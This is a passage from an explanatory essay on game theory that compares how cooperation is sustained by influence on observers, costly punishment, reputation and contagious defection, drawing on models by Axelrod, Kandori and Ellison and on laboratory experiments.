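Only a few people can have this advantage at once. If two leaders choose at the same time and share the group's attention equally, each gets back only 0.75. Best's condition sets a similar limit. In a public goods game, each defection lowers every player's payoff by r/n, and defecting earns a player 1 − r/n more than contributing, so the informed share must be below r/n. At r = 3, this means that fewer than three people on average can be informed, however large the group is.

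On the island, by contrast, a tenth of the population can be informed even if there are a million islanders, because a few followers are enough to give an informed islander a reason to cooperate. Best assumes that a hotel does the same harm to each islander however many there are, whereas the benefit of one contribution to each player shrinks as a public goods game grows. Mistakes also do less damage on the island. In the equilibrium Best describes, uninformed players copy the most recent informed player, so they would copy a mistaken defection only until the next informed player acted.

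Local benefits can have the same effect in a public goods game. If the people on one street share the benefit of keeping it clean, the relevant n is the number of people on the street, even if the city has a million inhabitants. With forty people, r = 3 and e = 1%, a self-interested resident could still gain by contributing. But the people who copy her also need to live there, because she gets nothing back from the efforts of those who live on other streets.

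If a contributor cares about others' welfare, the benefits don't need to return to her. She values the number of acts she brings about, which can stay the same even as their share of the total falls towards zero. In the earlier example with b = 3 and c = 1, a person whose act changes 99 later ones needs to give others' welfare a weight of only 0.005. If 30% of people ignore what they see and everyone else responds fully to one earlier act, she needs a weight of 0.13. Crabtree and colleagues calculate that without any influence, a contributor in a large group needs a weight above 1/r, which is 1/3 at r = 3.

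These figures again count very small benefits in full. In a group of a million at r = 3, even a hundred contributions give each person a benefit of only 0.0003, which a contributor may well ignore.

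## Enforcement by punishment and by reputation

In the public goods game with a hundred players and r = 3, a defector saves 0.97 and loses only 0.03 for each later contribution she discourages. A fine, by contrast, falls on her alone. If one observer takes 1 from her, defecting leaves her worse off than contributing, even in a group of a million. Others can also make her worse off by refusing to help her when she needs it. But a self-interested observer needs a reason to fine her or to refuse her help.

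### Who pays to punish?

Punishing someone usually takes time and effort and risks retaliation. Let x be what the punisher gives up and y what the wrongdoer loses. Suppose one member of the ten-player group keeps defecting, and a fine with x = 0.5 and y = 1 would make him contribute from then on. At r = 2.5, his contributions are worth 0.25 per round to each of the other nine. All nine gain equally, but only the punisher loses x, so each would prefer someone else to do it. This is the second-order free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain in *Why People Punish Defectors*, people who contribute but never punish earn more than punishers do. Punishing these people as well raises the same problem, because whoever does it also bears a loss.

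*When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) shows that a punisher can still gain overall if the group stays together long enough. In the ten-player example, she recovers the 0.5 she gave up to punish after two rounds. With a hundred players and r = 3, the defector's contributions return only 0.03 to her per round, so she needs 17 rounds. In either group, she would gain more if someone else punished the defector first.

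People cooperate more when others can punish them, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*. But punishment lowers a group's total earnings at first, and the group needs many interactions to make up the loss. Expressing disapproval alone is cheaper but, according to the same paper, works less well in the long run.

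### Axelrod's metanorms

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated voluntary punishment in which the punisher also loses points. Each of twenty players has four chances to defect. When a player defects, that player gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. Each of the others has a chance of seeing the defection that varies from one occasion to the next. Anyone who sees it may punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

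A strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. A player defects when the chance of detection is below her boldness, and her vengefulness is the probability that she punishes a defection she has seen. The players start with random strategies. After each generation, the program makes more copies of high-scoring strategies, drops low-scoring ones and adds a few random changes. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each.

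A little vengefulness is enough to deter defection. If each of the other nineteen players has an even chance of seeing a defection, a player no longer gains by defecting once the others punish about 4% of the defections they see. But each player would rather leave the punishing to others. Axelrod describes a player called Lee, who punished nine defections in one generation and scored −60, but would have scored −42 by punishing nobody.

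Boldness fell sharply at first because many players were vengeful. Vengefulness then declined because punishing others lowered a player's own score and brought no direct return. This made it safe to be bold again. After 100 generations, two populations were bold and rarely punished defectors, two had little boldness or vengefulness, and one still punished moderately and rarely defected. Axelrod pooled the changes from one generation to the next across all five runs and concluded that the norm collapses whatever the starting point.

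He then allowed players to punish anyone who saw a defection and let it pass. He calls a norm of punishing such people a metanorm. Players now had a selfish reason to punish defectors, because they could be punished for failing to. Vengefulness rose quickly, boldness fell, and a norm against defection took hold in all five runs. The norm still collapses if the population starts with too little vengefulness.

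The result depends on the assumption, which Axelrod calls critical, that a player is as vengeful towards people who fail to punish as towards defectors. A player who punished defectors but ignored those who let them off would avoid the losses that come with punishing the latter, at no risk, but the simulation does not allow this strategy. Metanorms can also uphold atrocious practices. Axelrod's example is a Texas lynch mob that burned down a courthouse in 1930 to kill a prisoner. When one man called the fire a shame, someone knocked him down with a bottle.

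### How a little conformity can stabilise punishment

In Henrich and Boyd's model, people acquire habits by copying others, especially successful people and the majority. Members of a group first contribute or defect, then may punish defectors, then may punish those who failed to punish, and so on for a fixed number of stages. Henrich and Boyd do not assume that people are equally vengeful at every stage. People who intend to contribute or punish fail to do so with a small probability e.

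Suppose nearly everyone contributes and punishes. Someone who contributes but never punishes saves money only when another person defects by mistake. With a hundred members and e = 1%, that happens about once a round, so she saves about x per round. In a group where nobody punishes, someone who stops contributing saves the cost of a contribution every round, which Henrich and Boyd assume is more than x. People who copy the successful are therefore less tempted to stop punishing than to stop contributing, so weaker conformity is enough to keep them punishing.

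Henrich and Boyd measure conformity on a scale from 0, where people copy only success, to 1, where they copy only what is common. Conformity has to exceed about ex/y to preserve punishment. If e = 1% and a punishment lowers the wrongdoer's payoff (y) three times as much as the punisher's (x), this threshold is about 0.003. Without punishment, conformity would have to exceed 0.5 to preserve cooperation, and at that level no new practice could spread. The thresholds differ so much partly because the model divides each difference in payoff by the largest difference possible at that stage, so when nobody punishes, even a tiny loss from contributing counts as the maximum.

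If conformity is too weak to preserve the punishment of defectors, it may still preserve punishment at a higher stage, where people have to punish less often. Punishing non-punishers is necessary only when one person defects by mistake and another then fails to punish the defector. Once punishment is stable at one stage, it gives people a reason to punish at the stage below, and so on down to contributing. In a group of ten with an error rate (e) of 1%, the second stage reduces punishers' payoffs by about a tenth as much as the first. In a group of a hundred, it reduces them by 63% as much, because most rounds contain at least one mistaken defection, so a large group may need many stages.

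Conformity preserves a habit of not punishing just as well, if most people don't punish. Henrich and Boyd suggest that punishment becomes common in some group by chance and then spreads as other groups copy that group's success. Conformists influence one another, but nobody in this model punishes to influence observers.

### Reputation and the refusal of help

Indirect reciprocity enforces norms by withholding help. In the usual model, two members of a large population meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give up c to provide the other, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. Observers then judge the donor good or bad, and later donors help her only if she is good. The donor's decision depends on the recipient's own record, whereas in upstream reciprocity it depends on whether someone has helped the donor. Refusing to help a bad person also punishes her, but the donor keeps c instead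 of losing x.

Suppose everyone shares the same opinion of each person, but that opinion is wrong with probability μ. A donor who helps when she should ends up with a good reputation with probability 1 − μ, and a donor who doesn't has one with probability μ. Helping therefore raises her chance of being good by 1 − 2μ. Between two turns as donor she is a recipient once on average, so a good reputation is worth b to her. Helping pays if

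(1 − 2μ)b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as fewer than a third of judgments are wrong. Reputation gives a self-interested person a reason to help because it brings the benefit back to her, which influence did not do in an earlier example with the same values. Everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium, since a good reputation is worthless if nobody rewards it.

The simplest way to judge donors is image scoring, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Anyone who helps is considered good, and anyone who refuses is considered bad. As Odouard and Price (2022) point out in *Tit for Tattling*, this penalises people for refusing to help defectors, which is what they are supposed to do. A donor gives up the same amount and gains the same reputation whether she helps a good person or a bad one, so if helping benefits her overall, she should help both. But once most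 donors do that, a bad reputation does no harm, and people gain by defecting.

Observers can solve this by considering the recipient's reputation. The table shows four rules that Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) compare in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | Good | Good | Good | Good |
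| Refused a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad person | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad person | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, a donor can refuse a bad person and remain good, so she has no reason to help him. The two rules differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad person.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes how Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable despite errors, and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". These rules can also depend on the donor's own reputation. Under all eight, helping a good person makes anyone good, refusing a good person makes anyone bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. A person who has lost her good reputation can therefore regain it by helping someone good. The rules differ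 in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad person, a bad donor who helps a bad person, and a bad donor who refuses a bad person. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging.

### When people disagree about who is good

These rules work well if everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad because she misread something he did, while Ben thinks he is good. If Ben helps Carl, Ann sees him help a bad person, and if Ann refuses to help Carl, Ben sees her refuse a good one. Under stern judging, either act produces a new bad opinion, so one disagreement can lead to two more. Under simple standing, only Ann's refusal does, because helping a bad person is acceptable. Under image scoring, the disagreement would not affect how they judge each other, but neither would have a reason to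 refuse to help a defector.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, find that most of the leading eight stop being stable when people form their own opinions of one another and sometimes misperceive what others do. Even when one of the eight becomes established, frequent errors may greatly reduce cooperation. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) shows that simple standing can still be stable under these conditions but stern judging never is, although stern judging had looked like the best rule for promoting cooperation when everyone agreed about reputations.

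Gossip can help by bringing opinions closer together. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) models the whole range from shared to private opinions, and RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, reports its main finding as the need for "sufficient synchronization of opinions". Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose that observers judge a donor by what the donor believes about the recipient, so Ann would ask whether Ben had reason to think well of Carl. The more often observers do this, the more easily cooperation becomes established under every rule in the table except image scoring, where it makes no difference. But Ann may not know what Ben thinks of Carl, which she needs to know to judge him this way.

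In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment* (2026), which Kobe University describes, Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues suggest that Ann could learn this from Ben's actions. Observers in most models reconsider only the donor, but here they also reconsider the recipient. One rule that worked particularly well, "recipient image scoring", treats anyone who receives help as good and anyone who does not as bad. When Ben helps Carl, Ann changes her mind about Carl, and the disagreement ends without gossip.

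Tham and colleagues tested over a million combinations of rules on a supercomputer. They found 61 that were stable and led to high cooperation, and all 61 had observers update their views of both people in some way. Many versions of the idea therefore work in the model, but Tham says researchers have yet to find out whether people form opinions like this. She also warns that judging people this way could lead to exclusion and bullying. If one donor wrongly refuses Carl, everyone who sees it may start refusing him, though he has done nothing.

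Here, too, a donor influences observers, because how she treats Carl changes how they will treat him. But this influence benefits Carl, not her, so it isn't her reason for helping.

Reputation also has a second-order free-rider problem, because keeping track of what others do takes effort. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, address it with a model in which anyone who does not contribute to the assessment system gets a bad reputation. People who did not see an act also depend on honest reports. In Odouard and Price's model, third parties judge people's reports as well as their actions, and treat silence like a lie. Occasional defections help keep this system working, because if nobody ever defected, people who would never report a defection could multiply unnoticed.

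### When costly punishment adds anything

If refusing help is enough to deter defectors, fining them wastes money. *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) examines this with a model in which donors can help, refuse, or pay x to make the recipient lose y. Everyone again holds the same opinions, which are wrong with probability μ.

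Donors can sustain cooperation by helping good people and either refusing to help bad ones or punishing them. If donors are to punish, observers must judge them as bad when they merely refuse to help a bad recipient. Donors then punish to protect their own reputations, which solves the second-order free-rider problem. A person with a bad reputation loses b in help and y through punishment, so helping is worthwhile if (1 − 2μ)(b + y) is greater than c, and punishing is worthwhile if it is also greater than x.

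Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation when opinions are too unreliable for refusal alone to sustain it. But donors then also punish many people who have done nothing wrong. The table shows the average combined payoff of a donor and a recipient per meeting in one of Ohtsuki and colleagues' examples, with b = 2, c = 1, x = 0.5 and y = 2. If nobody ever helps or punishes, the payoff is 0.

| Share of opinions that are wrong (μ) | Refusing bad people | Punishing bad people |
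|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.055 |
| 35% | Not stable | −0.23 |
| 40% | Not stable | Not stable |

When errors are below 25%, refusal does better than punishment. Between 25% and about 29%, punishment is the best stable arrangement, but only barely better than universal defection. Above that range, punishment is worse than universal defection. A harsher punishment, with y = 2.5, eliminates this narrow range because the extra harm to innocent people outweighs the extra deterrence. Ohtsuki and colleagues expect groups to give up costly punishment as their information about reputations improves, although a group may remain stuck with it for a long time. In their simulation of two groups with different norms, people who could move soon gathered in the group with the higher payoff.

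These figures apply when mistakes in both directions are equally common. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) argues that punishment has a larger role when people often fail to notice defections. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an experiment that gives their view indirect support. Participants in a public goods game punished one another less when they could later choose whether to help one another.

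### Seeing a few of a partner's past acts

In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the other person does. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study what happens when the cost can depend on the other person's action. Members of a very large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma with Gallice and Monzón's payoffs, where g is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator and l is what she loses by cooperating with a defector. Before choosing, each player sees a few of her partner's past acts, drawn at random from his whole history. A small fraction of people follow fixed habits whether or not these benefit them.

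A partner who has often defected is likely to defect again, and a player avoids losing l by defecting too. If her partner is about to cooperate, she gains g by defecting. When g is greater than l, she gains more by defecting against people who look trustworthy than against people who don't. Self-interested players then cooperate more with someone who always defects than with an honest person, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

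When g is less than l, players have more reason to defect on people with bad records. Cooperation is an equilibrium if players see at least two of a partner's past acts. Everyone cooperates with a partner who has no defections in the sample and defects on one who has two or more. After a single defection, some players cooperate and others defect. If players see only one past act, g must also be no greater than 1. Acemoglu and Jackson's condition for cooperation in a social dilemma is almost the same, because the threat to refuse must also be credible there.

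More information about a partner's past can help or hurt.

| What players see from each of the partner's past meetings | When cooperation is possible | Possible in Bendor and Swistak's exchange of favours (g = 1, l = 0.5)? |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner did | g < l | No |
| What both people did, or only whether both cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | No |
| What the partner did, but only if the other person cooperated | Always | Yes |

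If players learn only that a meeting went badly, the victim looks as bad as the culprit, so each defection damages two reputations. If each damaged reputation leads later partners to defect more than half the time, defections multiply until almost everyone defects. The system in the bottom row of the table works best because nobody learns when a player refuses to cooperate with a defector, so players can refuse defectors without harming their own records. Simple standing has much the same effect because it treats such refusals as good.

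In theories without people who have fixed habits, cooperation is possible in any prisoner's dilemma. For example, it can be sustained by contagious defection, in which victims of a defection go on to defect on others. Heller and Mohlin show that such arrangements break down once a few people behave the same way regardless of their incentives.

### Influence, punishment and reputation compared

All three mechanisms rely on someone seeing what a person does, but they differ in what happens next.

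| | Influence on observers | Costly punishment | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer learns | What one or a few people did, but not necessarily who they were | That a particular person defected | What a particular person did and, under most stable rules, whether the recipient was good |
| Whom her response affects | Everyone who shares the benefit of her contribution, as well as her own observers | The defector | The person whose reputation changed |
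| What her response costs her | The cost of contributing, if she follows a good example; she saves this by following a bad one, but may discourage others | The cost of punishing, and perhaps retaliation | Refusing saves the cost of helping, but may harm her own reputation |
| What the actor fears or hopes for | That others will cooperate less or more | A penalty | Losing or gaining help later |

Influence requires the least information. A train passenger who sees a stranger jump the barrier can copy him without knowing who he is, but she cannot refuse him a favour next month unless she recognises him. Influence also largely avoids the problem of getting people to enforce the norm. Under the trigger rule, a self-interested player who sees a defection stops contributing because it is in her interest, without needing a reward.

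The disadvantage is that her response mostly harms other people, and the defector's share of the harm shrinks as the group grows. Influence also gives him no reason to cooperate if he knows he is the last to act, whereas the threat of being fined or refused help later could still give him one.

Concern for reputation can also outweigh the wish to set a good example. Axelrod recounts that the night before his fatal duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote down his reasons for not fighting and added that he was reluctant to set a bad example. He fought anyway because he thought he would lose his usefulness in public life if he defied public opinion.

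Anonymity can separate influence from punishment and reputation as motives to cooperate. If observers see what a self-interested person does but never learn who she is, they can't punish her or change her reputation, so her only reason to cooperate is her influence on what they do. If they know who she is but will never face a similar choice, she has no such influence, and only punishment or reputation can give her a reason to cooperate.

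## Spreading defection and paying help forward: cases between influence and punishment

Observers who never learn who defected cannot fine the defector or refuse her a favour, but they can stop cooperating. Many game theorists call that punishment too. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) write that a player who meets a defection "punishes all future rivals" by defecting from then on. If "punishes" is the right word, this trigger rule is just another form of punishment.

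### Is answering defection with defection a punishment?

The argument for calling the trigger rule punishment is based on its effect on the defector. The rule is a threat, and the defector loses when others carry it out. In the ten-player game with r = 2.5, losing four later contributions worth 0.25 each to her would deter her as much as a fine of 1.

One can argue that spreading defection isn't punishment, because an observer who keeps her own money isn't targeting anyone, doesn't need to know who defected, and is doing what suits her anyway.

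Writers differ on what counts as punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, call spreading defection "a form of collective punishment". But Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, contrast it with punishment, which they associate with small groups whose members can see what each person does. Ohtsuki and colleagues treat defecting and punishing as separate choices. Guala, in *Reciprocity*, separates low-cost ways of deterring free riders from costly punishment. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, list six kinds of sanction, including one that is "automatic".

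Some of these premises prove less than they seem to. A loss can depend on what someone did without being a punishment. A man who overfishes a pond catches less the next year, for example, but nobody has punished him. A response can also be punishment even if it benefits the person who makes it. In Axelrod's simulation with metanorms, players punish defectors to avoid being punished themselves.

If the sixth of ten players defects, r is 2.5, and everyone follows the trigger rule after seeing one earlier act, the last four players defect too. Full contribution would have given everyone 1.50. The defector now gets 1.25, so the response leaves her 0.25 worse off. The five people who contributed before her get 0.25 each, so each loses 1.25, five times as much as she does.

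If the sixth player moves away before the pool pays out, she loses nothing from the others' response. The last four still defect, and would do so even if they knew she had gone, because her leaving does not change their own payoffs. A fine would be pointless because it could not reach her, but her influence can still give her a reason to contribute if she cares about the people she leaves behind.

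The case is harder when an observer would do better by forgiving a defection. At r = 3, a player who has just seen a defection expects to get back 1.10 if she contributes 1, because the next player will see only her act. If she defects anyway, to maintain deterrence or out of anger, she gives up an expected gain of 0.10 so that defectors will lose. She then has a punisher's motive, even though most of the harm falls on people other than the defector.

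### How defection spreads among strangers

The same question arises when people meet repeatedly without recognising one another. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what happened in her own meetings. In the basic model, people play the prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round. Under Kandori's contagious strategy, a person cooperates until she or one of her partners defects, and then defects for ever.

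Suppose Ann defects on Ben in a community of twelve. In the next round, both defect on somebody new, unless they meet each other. Four people are then defecting, and the number keeps growing until defectors mostly meet other defectors. Ann's defection thus leads people who don't know that she started it to defect on her. The chance that her partner defects is 9% in the second round, 26% in the third, 51% in the fourth and almost 80% in the fifth.

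If Ann defects, she gains at once and loses later, so she cooperates only if she cares enough about later rounds. In a larger community she must care more about them, but not much more, because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. Defection takes at least seven rounds to reach a hundred people and at least twenty to reach a million.

Ben is harder to motivate, because someone who meets a defection in the first round knows that hardly anyone else is defecting yet (Pei 2023, *Lecture 16*). Ben could slow the spread by cooperating, and so have more rounds with cooperative partners. Kandori solves this by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses so much that Ben will not risk it. In a large community, this loss would have to be implausibly large.

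Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, calculate when both Ann and Ben will follow the contagious strategy in a community of twelve, and they also let people meet in groups larger than two. In each round, a cooperator earns a payoff equal to the share of her group mates who cooperate, from 0 to 1, and a defector earns the same plus a bonus α. The table shows the values of α for which the contagious strategy is an equilibrium.

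| Chance of another round | Meeting in pairs | Meeting in groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.003 to 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.004 to 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 to 0.70 | 0.005 to 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 to 0.97 | 0.006 to 0.98 |

Above the upper limit, Ann gains by starting to defect. Below the lower limit, Ben may prefer to avoid spreading the defection. Groups of six make cooperation easier at both limits because a defection reaches five people at once, so it returns to Ann sooner and Ben can do little to stop it.

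Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) removes the need for a large loss by adding an amnesty. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a person in a fully cooperative community is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Someone who has met a defection knows that at least one other person is already spreading it, so her own defection does less additional damage and she prefers to defect. Forgiveness in Gallice and Monzón's model works similarly, since in both models people carry out a threat only if it is mild enough.

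With an amnesty, people who are patient enough can cooperate whatever the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. They can do without the random number by splitting the rounds into, say, thirty separate games and playing each game every thirtieth round. If the chance of another round is 0.99, the next round of the same game then counts only 0.74 as much as the present one. People are still patient enough not to start a defection, but too impatient to want to slow one down.

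### Mistakes and permanent defectors

Without an amnesty, a single mistake eventually ends cooperation, and in a large community somebody soon makes one. Kandori thought this fragility and the harm to innocent people might explain why such norms are rare. Ellison's amnesty lets the community recover, so people cooperate nearly all the time if mistakes are rare enough. But defection still spreads to people who have done nothing wrong. According to *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, more frequent mistakes therefore reduce welfare faster in such a community than among fixed partners.

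An amnesty does not help against someone who always defects, because she immediately restarts the spread of defection. Ellison pointed out that one such "crazy" player would defeat the contagious strategy. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous community if the number of permanent defectors is unpredictable, however patient everyone else is.

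They reason that anyone who always defects has the same effect as one more permanent defector. In a community of 10,000 that probably contains about a hundred permanent defectors, one more makes little difference to how much the others cooperate, so an ordinary member has little to lose by always defecting too. Suppose that each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, 2 from exploiting a cooperator and −1 from being exploited. If each person has a 1% chance of being a permanent defector, the average payoff of everyone else cannot exceed 0.74 in a community of 100, or 0.08 in one of 10,000. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), a later version, extends the argument to other anonymous games, including competition among many firms. Monzón reached a similar conclusion about occasional mistakes in large groups that act only once.

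One solution is smaller groups. At a rate of 1%, Sugaya and Wolitzky's calculations suggest groups of about a hundred. The other solution is for people to recognise one another and talk. Before playing, partners can compare lists of known defectors, then withhold cooperation from only the people listed. This works in much larger communities, but it replaces spreading defection with punishment of particular people.

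### Cooperation with robots that spread defection

Duffy and Xie tested the contagious strategy on 93 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each student belonged to a community of twelve, where most or all of the other members were "robots", computer players that followed the strategy. The students knew the robots' rule. Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted four rounds on average, and students played 15 to 22 games.

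| Group size | Bonus for defecting (α) | Highest α at which cooperating pays | People and robots | People's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1 and 11 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 and 11 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1 and 11 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1 and 11 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1 and 11 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2 and 10 | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 6 and 6 | 6% and 10% in two sessions |

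Students playing with eleven robots cooperated far more often when cooperation was profitable. In groups of six with α = 0.5, cooperation rose to 87% in the second half of the session. Kindness is an unlikely explanation, since robots gain nothing from it. The robots also didn't single anyone out, so these students apparently cooperated to avoid setting off defection that would spread back to them.

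Cooperation nearly disappeared when half of the community was human, although the contagious strategy was still an equilibrium. The students were willing to respond to defection, since those who had met a defection in the current game, or had defected themselves, then defected at least 95% of the time. But students who had neither met a defection nor defected themselves cooperated only 11% of the time in one session and 38% in the other. First-round choices did not differ significantly from those in the other treatments, so the students seem to have learned not to trust one another.

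In the last three games, three of the nine two-person communities always cooperated, three always defected, and the other three cooperated 10%, 20% and 70% of the time. Such variation is to be expected if cooperation and defection are both equilibria, though nine pairs is a small sample. The experiment shows that people respond sensibly to a threat they are sure of, but it gives little reason to think that strangers will come to believe in such a threat by themselves.

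### Passing help on

Upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has received help goes on to help a third person, is a friendlier counterpart to the contagious strategy. In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled it as a ring of people, each of whom can help only the next. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by b, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Everyone helps in the first round, and in later rounds only if the person behind them helped them in the previous round.

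If Ann refuses once, the next person refuses one round later, and so on around the ring. With n people, the refusal reaches Ann after n − 1 rounds, when she loses b. She therefore helps if

bδⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the ring can have at most eleven members at δ = 0.9 and only four at δ = 0.75. Contagious defection can sustain cooperation in much larger communities because each defector keeps spreading defection to new people, whereas a refusal in the ring passes along only one path.

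The threat to refuse has the same weakness as Ben's. Suppose the person behind Carla fails to help her, and Carla thinks it was a single mistake. If she helps the next person anyway, she gives up c but stops the refusal from travelling round to her, which is worth bδⁿ⁻¹ to her. So if the ring is short enough for Ann to want to help, it is also short enough for Carla to want to forgive. Refusing is in Carla's interest only if she expects the person behind her to keep refusing.

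Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, extended the ring model to general networks and found that cooperation still becomes less likely as the population grows, and that triangles and other short loops do little to prevent this. Such loops are common in real social networks and might bring help back to the giver quickly.

In 2007, Martin Nowak and Sébastien Roch found that paying help forward could not evolve by natural selection on its own, but that it could evolve and increase cooperation when combined with direct reciprocity between the same two people, or when people interact only with neighbours. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a thousand people pass on help with probability 0.9, each time to someone chosen at random. One act then leads to nine more on average, but each of those has only about a one in a thousand chance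 of benefiting the original helper. If helping costs her 1 and gives the recipient b = 3, she can expect to get back 0.027, so someone who accepts help and never passes it on does better.

As with influence on observers, a person who cares about others may be willing to help even if nobody helps her in return. With the values used earlier (b = 3, c = 1 and a weight of 0.2 on others' welfare), she will help as long as recipients are 50 percentage points more likely to help somebody else as a result. But here she influences the recipient instead of observers, and an act of help usually has only one recipient, however many people see it. A recipient can pass on help that nobody else saw, though.

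*Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* reports that people also pass on bad treatment. Contagious defection is a lasting version of this, in which a person treats each new partner badly because an earlier one treated her badly. The new partner is usually innocent, so it would be odd to call this punishment.

### A test for "without punishment"

In a loose sense, a norm lasts without punishment if people who respond to a violation do not single out the violator. The strict sense also requires that the violator bear no more of the harm from each response than other group members do on average, and that the responders be willing to respond the same way even if the violator were unharmed. In most experiments, hiding people's identities is enough to meet the loose definition. Telling whether the strict definition is met also requires knowing the responders'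 payoffs or motives.

| Model | Without punishment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gallice and Monzón's game, with forgiveness where needed | Strictly | An observer's defection hurts everyone else equally, and she would gain nothing by contributing |
| Nishihara's forest and Best's island | Strictly | Felling a tree or building a hotel hurts everyone and suits whoever follows the example |
| Alger's and Morsky and Akçay's thresholds | Strictly | People stop because too few others cooperate |
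| Contagious defection with Ellison's amnesty | Strictly | The next partner is random, and defecting suits anyone who has met a defection |
| Contagious defection when being exploited costs little | Loosely | People who have met a defection may prefer to cooperate |
| A ring of self-interested helpers | Loosely | Someone who did not receive help may prefer to restart the chain |
| Acemoglu and Jackson's social dilemma | Loosely | Each person makes one choice for two dealings, one of which is with the violator |
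| Fines and reputation rules, including the simulation by Crabtree and colleagues | No | The response singles out the violator |

The test is inconclusive for two people who deal only with each other, because a refusal to cooperate can then hurt only the violator.

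## Experiments on contributing without knowing one's position

In theory, the players in Gallice and Monzón's game can all contribute without anyone punishing a defector. Economists have since run the game in the laboratory with subjects who could not identify one another. The results can show whether people contribute more when they don't know their positions, and whether they do so to influence later players or because earlier players have contributed.

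### Public goods in groups of four

In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, Anwar and Georgalos (2024) recruited 96 people, mostly Lancaster University undergraduates, to play ten rounds in groups of four. The program formed new groups every round and put the members in random order. Each player had tokens worth £5 and either contributed them all or kept them. Contributions were multiplied by r = 3 and shared equally, so each contribution returned £3.75 to every member. The contributor lost £1.25, and the other three gained £11.25 between them.

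Subjects stated in advance what they would do after each sample they might see, and the program worked out which choice applied. Economists call this the strategy method, and the tables in the Zurich experiment are an example of it. The method shows how people would respond to a defection even in rounds where nobody defects.

There were three treatments with 32 subjects each. Players who saw two acts learned only how many of the two people had contributed.

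| Earlier acts seen | Positions | Lowest r for full contribution | Contributed if they had seen no defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hidden | 2.67 | 82% |
| 1 | Hidden | 2 | 82% |
| 2 | Known | 4 (no longer a dilemma) | 74% |

Contributions were 8 percentage points higher when positions were hidden. Anwar and Georgalos report this difference as statistically significant, but their test treats 640 choices by 64 people as independent, which overstates the evidence. The figures also include the first two players in each group, who could work out their positions in both treatments.

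Anwar and Georgalos conclude that full contribution unravels when people know their positions, but it unraveled only partly. The theory predicts that nobody will contribute in this case, yet among players who knew their positions and had seen no defection, 84% contributed in the first position, 74% in the second, 78% in the third and 60% in the last.

Third and fourth players had both seen two contributions, but only the third had someone left to influence. The gap of 18 percentage points between their contribution rates is therefore a rough estimate of how many people contributed to influence others. The 60% who contributed in last place must have had another reason. Only about 35% of last players contributed after two defections, so many of the 60% seem to have contributed because earlier players had.

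Subjects were also more forgiving than the trigger rule allows. When positions were hidden, 28% of third and fourth players contributed after two defections. After one contribution and one defection, 78% contributed, though this average appears to include some earlier players. The theory predicts no contributions in either case.

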